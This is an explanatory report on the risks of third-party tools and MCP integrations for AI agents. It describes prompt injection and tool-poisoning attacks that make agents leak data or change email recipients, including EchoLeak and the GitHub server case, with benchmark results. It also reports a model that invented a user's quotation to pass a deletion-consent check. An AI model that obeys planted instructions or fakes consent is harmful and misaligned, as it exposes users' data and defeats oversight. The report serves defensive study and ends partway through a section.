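# Managing risk from third-party tools and plugins connected to AI agents

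## How AI agents connect to outside tools

AI agents are software systems that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, and they do much of their work through other people's software. An agent that books business travel, for instance, needs a calendar, an airline's booking service and a payment system, and the agent's maker has usually written none of them. Each connection adds a supplier, its code, the text its service returns and whatever access the user has granted. Two fields deal with the resulting risks. Computer security studies how the connections fail and how attackers abuse them. Third-party risk management, which banks practise under detailed rules, covers how a firm selects, contracts with, monitors and leaves its suppliers.

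### Agents, tools and integrations

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that perceives inputs from its environment, keeps state between turns, plans and executes actions towards a goal, and changes its environment by calling tools or communicating with other agents. This report uses a shorter definition, in which an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by choosing and calling tools. A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as searching email or making a payment. The model needs tools because on its own it can only produce text. That text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to follow them (OpenAI, *ChatGPT plugins*, 2023).

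Companies offer tools under several names, and the names change. Anthropic uses "connector" for a link between its Claude models and an outside service such as a calendar or an issue tracker. OpenAI used the same word until December 2025, when it renamed its connectors "apps", according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT App Directory and Opens Apps SDK in Preview*. In July 2026, according to the software vendor Alpic, OpenAI merged these apps with the plugins of its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* now defines a "plugin" as a package that can hold apps, skills or both.

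A "skill" is the simplest of these. Agent Skills documents an open format in which a skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions and optional scripts. A skill may not connect to any outside service, but an agent that loads one still reads a third party's instructions and may run a third party's code. "Integration" here means any third-party tool, plugin, connector or skill connected to an agent.

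### The parts of the Model Context Protocol

Most of these products now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard for finding and calling tools. Before MCP, developers typically wrote a custom wrapper for each new tool. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes that approach as unworkable once there are many tools.

The standard's architecture guide, Model Context Protocol (2026), divides the work among three parts. The host is the AI application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is a program that offers tools. The client is a component the host creates to maintain its connection to one server, so a host connected to three servers runs three clients.

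A local server runs on the user's own machine and typically serves one client, while a remote server runs on its operator's infrastructure and serves many. A firm that uses a local server runs outside code on its own computers. With a remote server, the firm's data goes to someone else's computers, and the operator can change what the server does without the firm installing anything. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* notes that this freedom to update is an advantage for developers.

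Much of the responsibility for safety falls on the host. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, the host decides which connections to permit, obtains the user's consent and combines the material that comes back from the clients. But the standard covers only the exchange of messages, not how an application uses its model or manages the text it collects, so two hosts can both comply with MCP and protect their users very differently.

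### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a bank runs an agent to process invoices from its suppliers. The agent has three integrations. One reads the accounts mailbox and can send replies. Another searches a document store that holds contracts and purchase orders. The third, a company-lookup service written and operated by a small outside firm, returns a company's registered name, address and status. The agent compares each invoice with the contract, looks up the supplier and prepares a payment for a member of staff to approve. The listing site Drio includes a real lookup service of this kind, a server with 23 tools for searching the business registries of Norway, Denmark, Finland and Sweden.

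Before the agent can use any tools, the host requests a tool list from each server. Each entry contains the tool's name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema that formally specifies the inputs it accepts. According to the Model Context Protocol guide, the host merges the lists from all servers into one and makes it available to the model. Each server's list specifies how long the host may reuse it (five minutes in the guide's example), so the host does not have to request it again for every task.

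The descriptions then enter the model's context, the text it takes into account when producing its next output. The model has little besides the tool's name, schema and description to judge what the tool is for, and the tool's author wrote all three.

An invoice now arrives from a company whose name does not quite match the one in the contract. The model chooses the lookup tool and writes a structured request with the tool's name and the supplier's registration number. The host intercepts the request before anything happens outside the model, and can stop and ask a person. The Model Context Protocol tool specification recommends ("SHOULD") but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a call, and it leaves the form of any approval step to the application. Claude users can allow a call once or choose "Always allow", after which the prompt for that tool no longer appears.

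If nobody refuses, the client sends the request to the lookup server, which runs its own code, queries the registries and prepares an answer. If a tool acts inside someone's account, as the email tool does, its server also needs an access token, a credential that lets one service act in another on a user's behalf. A server that needs a missing detail or a confirmation can reply with a question, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

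Finally, the result enters the model's context. The model reads the registry entry along with the invoice, the contract and the descriptions of all the other tools, then decides whether to prepare the payment, search for an older contract, or write to the supplier. The specification recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. This check can confirm that the reply has an address field, but not that the address is right.

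### The parties behind a connection

Even this small agent depends on a good many organisations.

| Party | What it does | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains and runs the language model | The AI company whose model reads the invoices |
| Agent maker | Builds the host application and its approval steps | A software vendor, or the bank's own developers |
| Tool author | Writes the server's code and the tool descriptions | The small firm behind the lookup service |
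| Hosting company | Runs the machines on which a remote server operates | A cloud provider that the lookup firm pays |
| Registry | Lists integrations so that others can find them | The catalogue where the bank's developers found the lookup server |
| Data source | Supplies the content that a tool returns | The national business registries, and anyone who emails the bank an invoice |

One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, provides a model, builds host applications and runs a catalogue. In other cases every row describes a different organisation, and the bank may have a contract with only one or two of them. The people who send invoices have not agreed to any terms, but their text reaches the model just as the tool author's does.

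A registry is a public or company catalogue where people find and install integrations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project launched an official registry as a preview in September 2025 and published its code so that anyone could build a compatible one (Model Context Protocol, 2025). According to the MCP documentation, the registry holds metadata, meaning descriptions of servers and where to find them, and its backers include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of how authors describe their servers, found that any developer or organisation can publish a server that follows the MCP specification, whereas a few providers control older marketplaces. Company catalogues are more selective, though the depth of review varies even within one catalogue, as the "verified" and "community" labels in Anthropic's *Connectors directory* indicate.

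### From ChatGPT plugins to a shared standard

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Klarna, Slack and Zapier, were the first outside developers. The main features of the design are still in use. A developer wrote a file with separate descriptions of the plugin for the user and the model, and ChatGPT placed the documentation of each enabled plugin in the model's context. OpenAI also reported that its testers had found ways that plugins without safeguards could manipulate the model through injected instructions and send fraudulent email. It expected open standards to emerge.

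OpenAI retired its plugins in 2024. Users could start new plugin conversations until 19 March and continue existing ones until 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that November. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP was first designed for a single application connecting to a program on the same machine. OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025. Microsoft also adopted it across several services, according to TechTarget's *How the Model Context Protocol simplifies AI development*.

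In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after much of the world's open-source software. Anthropic founded the new body with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, lists eight founding "platinum" members at $350,000 each, including Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft. Competitors therefore pay for and maintain the protocol together, but the thousands of servers that use it remain the responsibility of whoever wrote them.

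Use has grown quickly since. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build MCP software. By July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported close to half a billion a month across their main kits. The later figure covers more programming languages, and downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, gives a better sense of actual use, with agents now making nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries there.

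Nobody has a firm count of MCP servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the whole official registry in August 2026 and found 21,643. Counts vary widely by catalogue. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a study of 17 marketplaces, gives 45,340 entries for Baidu's MCP World and 1,088 for Tencent's. Many listed servers also can't be reached. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that only 76 of 179 remote addresses from two large directories accepted a connection within five seconds.

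The adopters include financial firms such as London Stock Exchange Group and the asset-tokenisation platform Securitize, according to Weldon's *MCP* (2026), an article for the risk managers' association GARP. Agents can now also connect to personal accounts. OpenAI added plugins for iCloud mail and calendars to every ChatGPT plan in October 2026, according to *Versioonimärkmed* (2026), the Estonian edition of its release notes. These plugins let ChatGPT find emails, check the user's schedule and update calendar events. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) describes apps from outside developers that let users take actions such as ordering groceries from within a conversation.

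### What differs from an ordinary software interface

Programs have called other companies' services through application programming interfaces for decades, and agent integrations have much in common with this practice, including third-party code, logins and services that may go down. In ordinary software, a developer usually decides in advance which service the program will call, when, and with what data, and a reviewer can find the calls in the code. Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools, by contrast, are "model-controlled", according to the protocol's specification. The model chooses them at run time based on how it interprets the request. Anthropic notes that once a user has connected an app, Claude can use it in a conversation without the user naming it.

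The bank therefore cannot list the sequence of calls that next Tuesday's invoices will produce, even though it can list every tool its invoice agent might call. Setting permissions for each tool separately does not remove the risk because, as Chu points out, a combination of actions can cause harm even when each one is authorised. For example, the invoice agent is allowed to read contracts and send email, so it could email a confidential contract to a supplier, which nobody at the bank intended.

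The other difference is that an agent's tools share one context. A conventional invoicing program would store the lookup service's reply in a database field, and barring a programming error, the reply could not change how the program used the mailbox. In an agent, one model reads the reply together with the bank's instructions and the text from every other tool. Felendler and colleagues found that existing implementations generally place full tool schemas and outputs in the context, where they take up room that the model needs for the task. To save room, Anthropic suggests that people with ten or more active connectors load tools only on demand. A more serious problem is that text from one tool can influence what the model does with another. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which an outsider plants text in material that the agent reads and the model follows it as an instruction.

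In some newer designs, the model first receives the request, then loads only the tool definitions it needs and writes a short program that calls the tools in a separate environment. Intermediate results stay in that environment, and only the final result returns to the context, so the lookup service's full reply might never reach the model. Outside text can still get through, however, because the program has to process the reply, and if the program fails, the model receives the error message and uses it to try again. In tests on ten MCP servers, Felendler and colleagues found that this approach used much less text and finished faster, but they also identified sixteen classes of attack on systems of this kind, some of which depend on the model's ability to write and run code.

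## Hidden instructions in the data that tools return

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). People already knew that a user could prompt a language model to break its rules. Greshake and colleagues recognized that when an application lets the model read web pages and email, someone other than the user can attack it by putting instructions in that content. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems.

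The software developer Simon Willison coined the broader term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many people now confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something embarrassing. Developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection because they regard an embarrassing answer as the model vendor's problem.

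### How an honest tool carries an injection

Suppose an outsider emails the bank an invoice containing a passage addressed to any software that might process it. The mailbox tool fetches the message and returns all of it, as it should. The host then adds the result, including the passage, to the model's context. If the model treats the passage as part of its task, it writes the tool call the outsider wanted. The call looks to the host like an ordinary request from its own model for a tool the agent is allowed to use, and the server carries it out with the bank's access.

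The mailbox tool has no bug and its author meant no harm, so a review of its code would find nothing to correct. In tool poisoning, by contrast, the instructions are in the tool's own description or settings. The company-lookup service can also return injected instructions, because companies supply much of the information a business registry holds about them.

The weakness arises because the host joins everything a language model reads into one sequence of tokens, the short fragments in which a model reads and writes text. Model makers add markers that show which part came from the user and which from a tool, and they train their models to give tool results less authority. But the markers are only more tokens in the same sequence, and training only reduces the chance that the model will obey a planted instruction. As Willison puts it, models cannot reliably use an instruction's source to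 decide how much weight to give it.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no separate channel for data, and MCP does not supply one. In *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to systems that use the protocol, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note that nothing in the protocol enforces a boundary between instructions and data. They assign the remedy to the host, which would have to isolate outside material.

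Felendler and colleagues observe that agents that use MCP often treat what they retrieve as authoritative information about the task. A planted passage can therefore change which tools the agent calls, and in what order, without breaking any access rule.

### When an injection can do serious harm

Many injections would achieve little. If an agent can only summarise public web pages, for example, an injection might make it produce a bad summary. Willison argues that an attacker can steal data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta".

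The last of these is easy to overlook. Like an email tool, any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or offers the user a link can send data out, because the web address can contain the data. Even the bank's lookup tool, which only reads a registry, sends its queries to another firm's computers. Willison also points out that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and a user may assemble the trifecta from three integrations that each looked harmless alone.

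Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously and should require a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes of state. A fraudulent payment or a deleted file does damage even if no data leaves the firm.

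The invoice agent has all three properties, since it reads mail from strangers, searches confidential contracts, and sends replies and prepares payments. The bank could accept mail only from known suppliers, although a criminal may have taken over a supplier's mailbox. It could remove the agent's access to the contracts, but then the agent could no longer check invoices against them. The remaining option is to restrict the agent's replies and payments, for instance by letting it write only to approved addresses and having staff release each payment.

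Meta also allows an agent to move from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it might search the internet and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal system. The order matters because the text it read online stays in its context while it uses the internal system.

The rule is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack, but it covers only part of the danger. Meta lists misinformation in the agent's answer among the "lower consequence" outcomes that the rule doesn't prevent. A wrong answer could still be expensive for a bank that relies on an agent to check whether a supplier is genuine.

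### EchoLeak and the GitHub server

Two cases from 2025 show the full combination in widely used products. The first involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's own email, documents and chats. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single outside email make Copilot leak data. The attack worked if the recipient later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email as background, even if the recipient had never opened the email or clicked on anything.

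Aim's researchers got past a Microsoft filter for injected instructions and restrictions on where Copilot's answers could send data. The flaw exposed whatever Copilot could read on the user's behalf, which might include mail, stored files and Teams conversations. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, fixed it on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. Customers had nothing to install, but they also could not have fixed the flaw themselves and depended on Aim to report it and Microsoft to act.

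The second case involved GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work in both. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an outsider could post instructions in a public repository's issues, the threads where anyone can report a problem, and wait for the owner's agent to read them. The agent then copied material from the owner's private repositories into a proposed code change that anyone could see. Willison notes that this one server supplied all three parts of the trifecta.

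Accounts differ on whether criminals used the GitHub weakness. Shen and colleagues write that attackers planted malicious files in public repositories in early 2025. Willison describes GitHub issues that an attacker could have filed, and treats the case as one of many that researchers had reported. Invariant's publication fits Willison's account better, because it describes a demonstration in repositories that Invariant's researchers had set up. The demonstration is evidence that the attack worked, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

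GitHub could not fix this with a conventional patch, because its server had no faulty code. The server had retrieved an issue and opened a code change for a user who was entitled to do both. GitHub later added an optional "lockdown mode", which withholds material in public repositories if its author lacks permission to change the code there. Users who turn it on lose some of the server's usefulness, since public issue lists exist largely to collect reports from strangers. Owners can also limit the agent's permissions to a single repository.

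Willison lists more than a dozen similar reports since April 2023, about products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left, but the models still tended to follow planted text. When a user combines tools from several vendors, no single vendor can see or close every route by which data could leave.

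### How often attacks succeed

Since these reports, several organisations have measured how well models resist injection. The security firm Gray Swan ran the largest public test, a contest it designed with the British and American government AI testing institutes and with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, and those written for one model often worked on others.

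Gray Swan then built a benchmark from the contest entries. It selected 1,804 attacks that had transferred well between models and set them in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document released with the model in September, gives benchmark results for one, ten and fifteen attempts.

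| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at fifteen attempts, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran these tests, but Anthropic chose what to publish, and developers may not all have had the same safeguards switched on. The differences between companies are still too large for test conditions alone to explain.

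The breakdown by setting is the most relevant result for someone connecting tools to an agent. Within fifteen attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used tools.

In OpenAI's own tests, its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, which arrive in the user's own message, and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The indirect rate is about 75 times the direct rate, so a firm that tests an agent only by typing hostile messages into it will learn little about the danger from its integrations. These rates can't be used to rank GPT-5.6 Sol against the Claude models, because the attacks were different.

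Fixed tests of known attacks overstate how well a model is protected against attackers who adapt. Results for Opus 5 give some idea of how much the choice of test matters. When the model came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's test. By September, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks had been added, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model.

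For coding and computer use, Anthropic therefore also uses an automated attacker that Gray Swan has trained to improve with practice. It gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The browser test works differently, with ten attempts per scenario using attacks that testers had first developed against an older model. The results for Fable 5.1 vary enormously:

| Test | Attempts that succeeded, without filters | Scenarios breached, without filters | Attempts that succeeded, with filters | Scenarios breached, with filters |
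|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows show how much more often a stronger attacker succeeds against the same model on the same tasks. The success rate rose even more for Opus 5, from 2.68% of attempts to 90.93%. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test and expects real attackers to do worse, since they seldom know the exact deployment and risk detection each time they try. That expectation is reasonable for a system a firm has built privately, but it is less reassuring for an off-the-shelf agent used by thousands of firms, because attackers can buy the same agent.

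This second table omits tool use. Anthropic's 0.0% for tool use comes only from the fixed collection of attacks, and the system card has no matching test with an attacker that adapts. The bank should treat the figure as encouraging, but not as a forecast.

A customer who has assessed Fable 5.1 is relying partly on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's software passes it any request that a separate classifier suspects of involving dangerous cyber activity. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was among those requests, and none was among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, since the classifier had removed the requests that looked most like attacks.

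### Why the number of attempts matters

A low rate per attempt can give false comfort, because sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). At Fable 5.1's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, where five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs, an attacker would need nearly 1,000 attempts for a 50% chance.

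Those attempts can be spread across many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can affect every agent that summarises it. The chance that at least one customer of a popular agent is harmed may be large even if the risk to any particular bank is small.

Real attempts are not independent, so published results differ from the formula. One reason is that some tasks are much easier to subvert than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding on one task and no chance on another. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has about an 87% chance of having breached the first task and no chance of having breached the second. The average is about 43%, well below the 63% the formula gives. In general, if success rates differ between tasks but stay constant across attempts, putting the average rate into the formula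 overestimates the chance of a breach.

Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, shows this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten, which is close, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. Fable 5.1's coding results are even further from the formula's predictions. At 2.05% per attempt with filters on, 200 independent attempts would breach about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker breached only 18.

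The formula errs in the other direction when an attacker learns from early failures. The chance of success then rises with each attempt, so an estimate based on the first few attempts is too low. Defenders can also learn. A firm that notices ten strange emails may block the eleventh, so k depends partly on how well the firm monitors its agents.

When the same hidden instructions reach the same model in a thousand inboxes, the outcomes tend to be correlated, so the attack may fail in nearly all of them or succeed in many at once. The expected number of victims is still p times k, but the correlation makes it more likely that an attack has either no victims or a great many.

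### Model training and filters

The most convenient defence for customers is a model trained to ignore planted instructions, because it requires no work from them and the agent loses no functions. Training has made models better at this. In Anthropic's browser test without filters, attacks succeeded in 6.04% of attempts against Fable 5 and 2.64% against Fable 5.1.

But resistance does not carry over reliably from one setting to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its screen, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A more capable model can also be less resistant, so a customer who upgrades for better abilities may get weaker protection. When the models reasoned before answering, the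 stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 and 90.93% against Opus 5.

Filters are a second layer of defense. Anthropic uses "probes" that inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. A feature called auto mode adds a classifier that checks the model's outgoing tool calls and blocks dangerous ones, so an attack has to get past both checks.

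With the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, down from 38. A filter like this therefore helps a lot against an attacker who gets one attempt, but very little against one who gets 200. Older coding figures for Opus 4.8 show a similar gain per attempt, with VentureBeat giving success rates of 7.03% without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

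Willison is deeply suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, since 95% is "very much a failing grade" in web security. If such a filter cut an attack's success rate from 20% to 1%, an attacker would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

The best published result for filters comes from browser agents. With auto mode on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios, and The Decoder reports that none succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in an earlier version of the test. The testers had prepared the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the filters, so The Decoder's headline goes too far in suggesting that the problem may be solved. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, the true breach rate could still be nearly 3%. The Decoder also reports OpenAI's admission that prompt injection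 may never be fully solved.

Filters that are too strict also block legitimate work. An invoice, for example, may contain ordinary instructions such as "pay by Friday." Filters can interfere with one another, too. In the earlier coding test, the classifier meant to stop cyber misuse sent 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, where attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

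### Keeping untrusted text away from planning

Training and filters are meant to make a model less likely to obey planted text. A more radical approach is to design the system so that the part that decides what to do never reads such text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describes one such system, called CaMeL.

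CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first sees the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take, but it does not see what the tools return. The second extracts information from the untrusted material, such as the total on an invoice, but it cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, the software checks that record against rules the developer has written.

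In the bank's case, the first model might plan to read the invoice, find the matching contract, compare the totals and prepare a payment to the account named in the contract. A planted instruction to send the contract to a stranger could not add that step, because the first model makes the plan before the second model reads the instruction. If the plan included a reply to the sender, a rule could stop the reply from containing anything from the contract store.

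The newer MCP designs also have a model write a program, but Felendler and colleagues point out that in these designs, outside text can influence the code the model writes next. CaMeL's designers set out to prevent this.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office-like tasks that researchers use to study prompt injection. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text, which raises the running cost. For a bank, the trade-off might be worthwhile, because an attack that the rules exclude fails no matter how many times it is tried.

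The guarantee covers what the agent does with data, not whether the data are true, so the second model can still copy a false total from a fraudulent invoice. Somebody also has to write the rules for every tool and keep them up to date. The design is poorly suited to some tasks, such as reading an email and following its instructions, because the plan then has to depend on the email and can't be kept separate from it.

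Application developers can build designs like this one, but Willison notes that they do not help end users who combine tools on their own. The bank could ask for such a design when it buys or builds its invoice agent, but an employee who adds a connector to a general-purpose assistant cannot. Willison advises such users to avoid the three-part combination altogether.

### Asking a person to confirm

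When an agent must have all three dangerous properties, the usual safeguard is for it to ask a person before acting. TechRepublic recommends requiring human approval for payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. Approval takes time and removes some of the convenience the firm bought the agent for. Meta concedes that confirmation works poorly for agents that run in the background, where nobody is waiting to answer.

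People also stop reading approval requests. Shen and colleagues list "consent fatigue" as a threat, and Meta mentions users who blindly confirm a warning, though it gives no figure for how often this happens. Invariant Labs, which ran its GitHub demonstration in Claude Desktop, observed that many users choose "Always allow" and stop following what the agent does. A bank clerk who approves 200 correct payments in a week can easily miss a changed account number in the next one.

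Even an attentive user may see nothing wrong. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, explains that the second objective in Gray Swan's contest was to hijack the agent without the user noticing. A user who sees only the agent's summary of its plan is relying on a model that the attacker may have influenced. An approval screen should therefore display the recipient, amount and attachments taken directly from the tool call.

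Some developers now have their agents ask people for approval less often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now defaults to auto mode, which lets a classifier decide on many actions without interrupting the user. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, interprets the change as a sign of the company's confidence. The classifier may well be better than a person who clicks "yes" every time, and it lets people concentrate on the few actions that matter most. If a bank used it to approve payments, though, a classifier that makes some errors would replace a named person who is answerable for the decision.

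Software outside the model also has to collect the approval. During internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a check required the user's explicit consent to a deletion, and the model passed it by making up a quotation from the user. No attacker was involved, and Anthropic saw such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. But the check relied on the model to report the user's consent, and an attacker could exploit the same flaw with a planted instruction.

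## Tools that are malicious or change after approval

The bank's mailbox tool passed on a hostile invoice, but the tool itself was not malicious. In other cases, an integration's author may have built it to do harm, or may change it or lose control of it long after the bank approved it.

Tool poisoning, which hides instructions in a tool's description or settings, works only if a model follows them, whereas harmful code in the tool itself can run without a model. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws and malicious code in open-source software, describes a package that imitated the official MCP server for Postgres databases. Its code sent out data that included the computer's name. The code ran as soon as someone installed the package, before any model had read anything, so a model better at resisting hidden instructions would not have prevented the attack.

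A safe tool may also become harmful later because its owner changes it or someone else takes it over. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three malicious versions of an MCP server package from Postman, which makes software for developers. The entry cites reports on Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm, the main public catalogue of JavaScript packages.

A check that catches one of these problems can easily miss another. Reading a tool's description carefully will not reveal a fault in its code, and a code review covers only the version reviewed.

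### Why the agent need not call a poisoned tool

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, credit the term "tool poisoning" to Invariant Labs, the company behind the GitHub demonstration. The attack works because the model reads every loaded tool description when it plans, including descriptions of tools it will never use.

The description of the bank's company-lookup tool could also contain a false rule about where the agent should send email. The model would read this rule alongside the email tool's own description, and MCP doesn't stop one author from writing about another author's tool. If a clerk then asked the agent to reply to a supplier, the model might call the legitimate email tool with the wrong recipient.

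The lookup server receives no request in this example, so its logs show nothing unusual. To stop the attack, the bank would have to keep the lookup tool's description out of the model's context, which in practice means disconnecting the tool. Refusing every call to the tool would not help. Wang and colleagues point out that the attack also gets around permission rules, since a firm may restrict a new, unknown tool, but the attack does its damage through a tool the firm already trusts.

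### How often models obey poisoned descriptions

Wang and colleagues built MCPTox, the first large test of this attack, from 45 working MCP servers with 353 real tools. Each of its 1,348 cases pairs a harmless user request with one poisoned tool, placed in the model's context next to the real server's tools. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned tool's description.

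The tests covered 16 models, four of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 20 agents. Attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest attack success rate, at 72.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-14b with reasoning off had the lowest, at 5.1%.

The most successful attacks altered a detail of a tool call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. These worked 46.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for two kinds of attack that had to make the model call a different tool. A person would also find the altered detail harder to notice, because the agent still sends an email, as the user asked.

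Models hardly ever recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the instruction.

The headline figure is too low in one respect because it excludes calls to the poisoned tool itself, which the model attempted in 18.9% of the failures. The researchers left these out because a user might notice them, but a real attacker would still have benefited from them. The figure is too high in another respect because the researchers counted the calls that models wrote without checking whether those calls would have run and caused harm.

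MCPTox also tested attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides instructions in what tools return, by moving them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the attacks written for MCPTox. Attacks designed for tool output evidently do poorly in tool descriptions, so a model's good published score against the first kind of attack is weak evidence that it will resist a malicious tool description.

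Wang and colleagues also concluded that more capable models are often easier to poison, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Turning on reasoning raised the attack's success rate against Qwen3-32b from 23.7% to 58.5%. But every model in the test dates from 2025 or earlier, and the pattern in newer results is less simple.

### Why most agent frameworks made no difference

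Developers often build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code that sits between the MCP connection and the model. A framework could inspect tool descriptions before the model reads them. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether any do. Both work at Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems.

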